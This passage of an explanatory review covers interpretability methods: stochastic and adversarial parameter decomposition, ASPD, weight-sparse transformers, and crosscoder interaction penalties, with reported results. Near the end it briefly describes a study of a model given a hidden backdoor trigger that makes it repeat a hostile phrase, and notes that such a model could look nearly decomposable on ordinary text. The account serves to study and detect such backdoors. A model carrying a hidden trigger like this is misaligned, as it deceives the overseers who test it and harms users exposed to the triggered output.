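Parameter decomposition looks for such units in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ

Each part measures how far its input points along v_c and writes a proportional amount along u_c. A matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

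A matrix can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix that copies its input unchanged can be split into one part that copies the first number and one that copies the second, or into one part for the direction (1, 1) and one for (1, −1). If every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one part for each input, while the second always needs both. Parameter decomposition selects the first because it is designed to find a split in which few parts are necessary on any given input.

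The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, also dates from 2025. It estimated each part's importance from gradients, kept a fixed number of the most important parts and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that each part took up as much memory as the whole network, that researchers had to choose the number of active parts in advance, and that the method recovered the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

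Their stochastic version trains a small function to predict the importance g_c(x) of each part on input x, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the part by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x))·r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 may lose any share of its strength. Apart from a second version of the middle term that masks one layer at a time, the training objective is

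loss = (error in reproducing W) + β₁·(change in the output under random masks) + β₂·Σ_c g_c(x)^p

The three terms make the parts add up to the original weights, keep the output the same when unimportant parts are weakened at random, and keep the number of important parts small.

The middle term makes this a test of interactions. Suppose two parts cancel each other out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. The method has to mark both as important, because random masks will often weaken one more than the other. The test is less informative about an OR, where either part is enough to produce the output, because marking one part as important protects the output however much the mask weakens the other. The method can then leave out a working backup, and its choice of which part to keep may be arbitrary.

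Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One represents many features in fewer dimensions, another does the same with an extra layer in the middle, and others compute in a compressed form or spread each mechanism over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of them, including two networks that were hard to decompose with the attribution-based version.

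### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD adds a search for the masks that damage the output most and a penalty on how often each part is important. The penalty makes the method less likely to combine unrelated computations into one part.

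They split the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings, into 38,912 possible parts. Only about 10,000 were used, and on average 205 of these were important at each position in a text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a short list of causes, although 205 parts are still a lot to understand for one predicted word.

The number of parts doesn't seem to depend much on how many the researchers allow. When they varied the limit from half to four times the original, the number in regular use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in the same model grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. VPD avoids this growth because its random masks often switch on parts that the method rates as unimportant. If it had split one mechanism into many specialised copies, the masks would switch on several at once and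 spoil the output.

The 205 parts don't reproduce the model exactly. The full model's average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when random masks weakened the unimportant parts and to 2.94 when the researchers removed all of them, which is the error the original model had after about 12% of its training.

Deliberately chosen masks did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, even though the search could weaken only parts with less than full importance.

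Random and chosen removals can have very different effects. Suppose 9,800 unimportant parts each change a logit by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards. Removing each part with probability one-half typically changes the logit by about 0.05, but removing all the parts that push it up lowers it by 4.9. The block matrix has the same weakness, because the bound depends on the sum of the weak connections, not on the size of a typical one.

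Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit noise in circuits that hardly matter in normal use. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that researchers are likely to make. That seems reasonable for explaining ordinary text but is less reassuring for safety work, where an unusual input might disturb many weak parts in the same direction.

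### Interactions between the parts

Their closest measurement of near-decomposability concerns the matrices that feed the MLP neurons. For each pair of parts, they multiplied how strongly the parts connect to the same neurons by how often both are important and strongly active at the same position. They scaled the score so that each part scores 1 with itself. If two parts connect to the neurons with identical weights, but the second is active at only a tenth of the positions where the first is, and equally strongly there, the first part's score for the second is 0.1.

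Most scores were far below 1. Many of the large ones lay within clusters of related parts, and others involved a few parts that interacted with almost everything. Those few parts don't fit into any module, so a researcher would have to include them when studying each one. Layer 1 had especially many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may be due to a fault in their decomposition of that layer.

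This looks like partial but weak evidence for near-decomposability. The researchers clustered parts that tend to be important at the same positions, and the score also rises when parts are important together, so some of the block pattern follows from the method. They call the measure crude and note that it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect modules. If the same MLP stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and does arithmetic with months, interactions between the two circuits would cause mistakes, so training should reduce those interactions. But training can only correct mistakes that occur on the training text. Two circuits that are never active together on that text could share neurons without any penalty, and might interfere on an unusual input that activates both.

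The parts also span several of the units that most circuit research uses, such as attention heads. In layer 1, one head pays the most attention to the previous word, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But VPD found one query part and one key part that produce attention to recent words in several heads, so a single head is only a piece of the module for this behaviour. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query parts hardly affected it.

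Even well-chosen parts can interact. When the model had to close an angle bracket, it gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two MLP parts lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to 0.693, more than the joint drop of 0.501, so the effects of removing the parts appear to overlap. On a logarithmic scale, the joint drop of 2.48 is instead larger than the sum of the separate drops, 2.05.

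As a final test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part of the model that responds to the beginning of emoticons, so that it would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same aim with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning did less damage than the edit to nearby text but more to text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, so most behaviours are probably harder to edit cleanly.

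### Larger models, weaker requirements

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied parameter decomposition to larger models. It split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts, and also decomposed one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Its method, ASPD, learns the parts together with an SAE-like dictionary of activation features, so that each feature switches one part on or off. It trains the active parts to reproduce their own matrix's output instead of the whole model's.

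In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't belong among several that activated the same part. Guessing would score 0.20. ASPD scored 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for VPD. Removing ASPD parts from Qwen's weights also affected the intended features more selectively than removing random parts did. For single features, removing ASPD parts was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, while removing VPD parts was 0.9 times as selective.

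These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet work well on larger models, though they come from the developers of a rival method. ASPD works on larger models partly because it drops the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that adding such requirements had mixed or negative effects. The parts ASPD finds may be easier to interpret, but its training no longer tests whether researchers can safely ignore the rest of the network.

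### Training networks to have fewer connections

Developers could also train a network to be modular from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero. The smallest circuits they found that could perform a set of simple tasks were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models with a similar training loss.

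The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, since performance fell severely when the researchers removed them and left the rest of the network in place. In an ordinary model, backup components often hide such damage. The researchers could also make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

The comparison at equal loss doesn't account for the larger network that a sparse model generally needs to match a dense one. A sparse network is one possible setting of a dense network's weights, so the best sparse model of a given size can't fit the training text better than the best dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the modest claim that weight-sparse models retain "some language modeling capability". The small circuits are also for simple behaviours, and circuits for more complicated behaviours may not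 shrink as much.

### Penalising interactions in the description

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to reduce interactions without changing the network. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. For every MLP neuron and every position in a text, the researchers found the feature that contributed most to the neuron's input. They then added a penalty on the contributions of all the others:

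penalty = λ · average of |u_j·(W_in·d_j)_k| over all features j except the largest

Here u_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is its direction in the layer before the neuron, and the expression in brackets is its effect on neuron k. If one feature supplies nearly all of a neuron's input, the other features can hardly change how the neuron responds to it.

In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the largest feature normally supplied 30% of the total size of these contributions. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error.

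The researchers then kept only the largest feature at each neuron and position in the second layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the crosscoder recovered using all its features, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty halved the performance of the full reconstruction. In the last layer, even the full reconstruction recovered only 13% of the performance the model lost when the researchers removed the MLP's output.

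An output can also have several causes even if each neuron has one main feature, because different neurons can have different largest features. And the penalty might hide interactions by merging features rather than remove them, as the nine-feature dictionary did with "blue" and "square". The penalised features were about as easy to describe as the original ones, which makes widespread merging less likely.

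Interactions may also be concentrated in the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. The researchers examined a version of the model with a hidden trigger that makes it repeat a hostile phrase. The trigger and part of the response produced much stronger interactions than most other text, although the crosscoder was not trained on examples of this behaviour. Testing such a model only on ordinary text could therefore make it look nearly decomposable.

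### What this reveals about ordinary models

The crosscoder results do concern an ordinary model, because the penalty changed only the crosscoder's description of the model. They show that choosing different features can considerably reduce the interactions researchers find, with little loss, at least in the early layers of a small model.

In weight-sparse transformers, small, separate circuits are enough for some language tasks, so those tasks don't require widespread interactions. But a dense model trained on the same text may solve them in a more entangled way, since nothing in its training rewards having few connections.

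*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* offers some evidence of such a difference. It reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models have an understandable role on their own, unlike the weights in dense models, including Pythia-70M. Dense models could still have modules, because a single weight may be as poor a unit of analysis as a single neuron. Combining weights with VPD revealed many parts with recognisable roles in a dense model.

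To connect the two kinds of model directly, the OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model and a set of "bridges" alongside an existing dense model. The bridges are linear maps that translate one model's activations into the other's. A system that combined layers from both models still predicted text well. This shows that the two models represent similar information between layers, but they could still compute it differently within a layer. Researchers can test this by changing a circuit in the sparse model, translating the change through a bridge and checking whether the dense model's behaviour changes as expected from the circuit, including on inputs that they didn't use to find the circuit.
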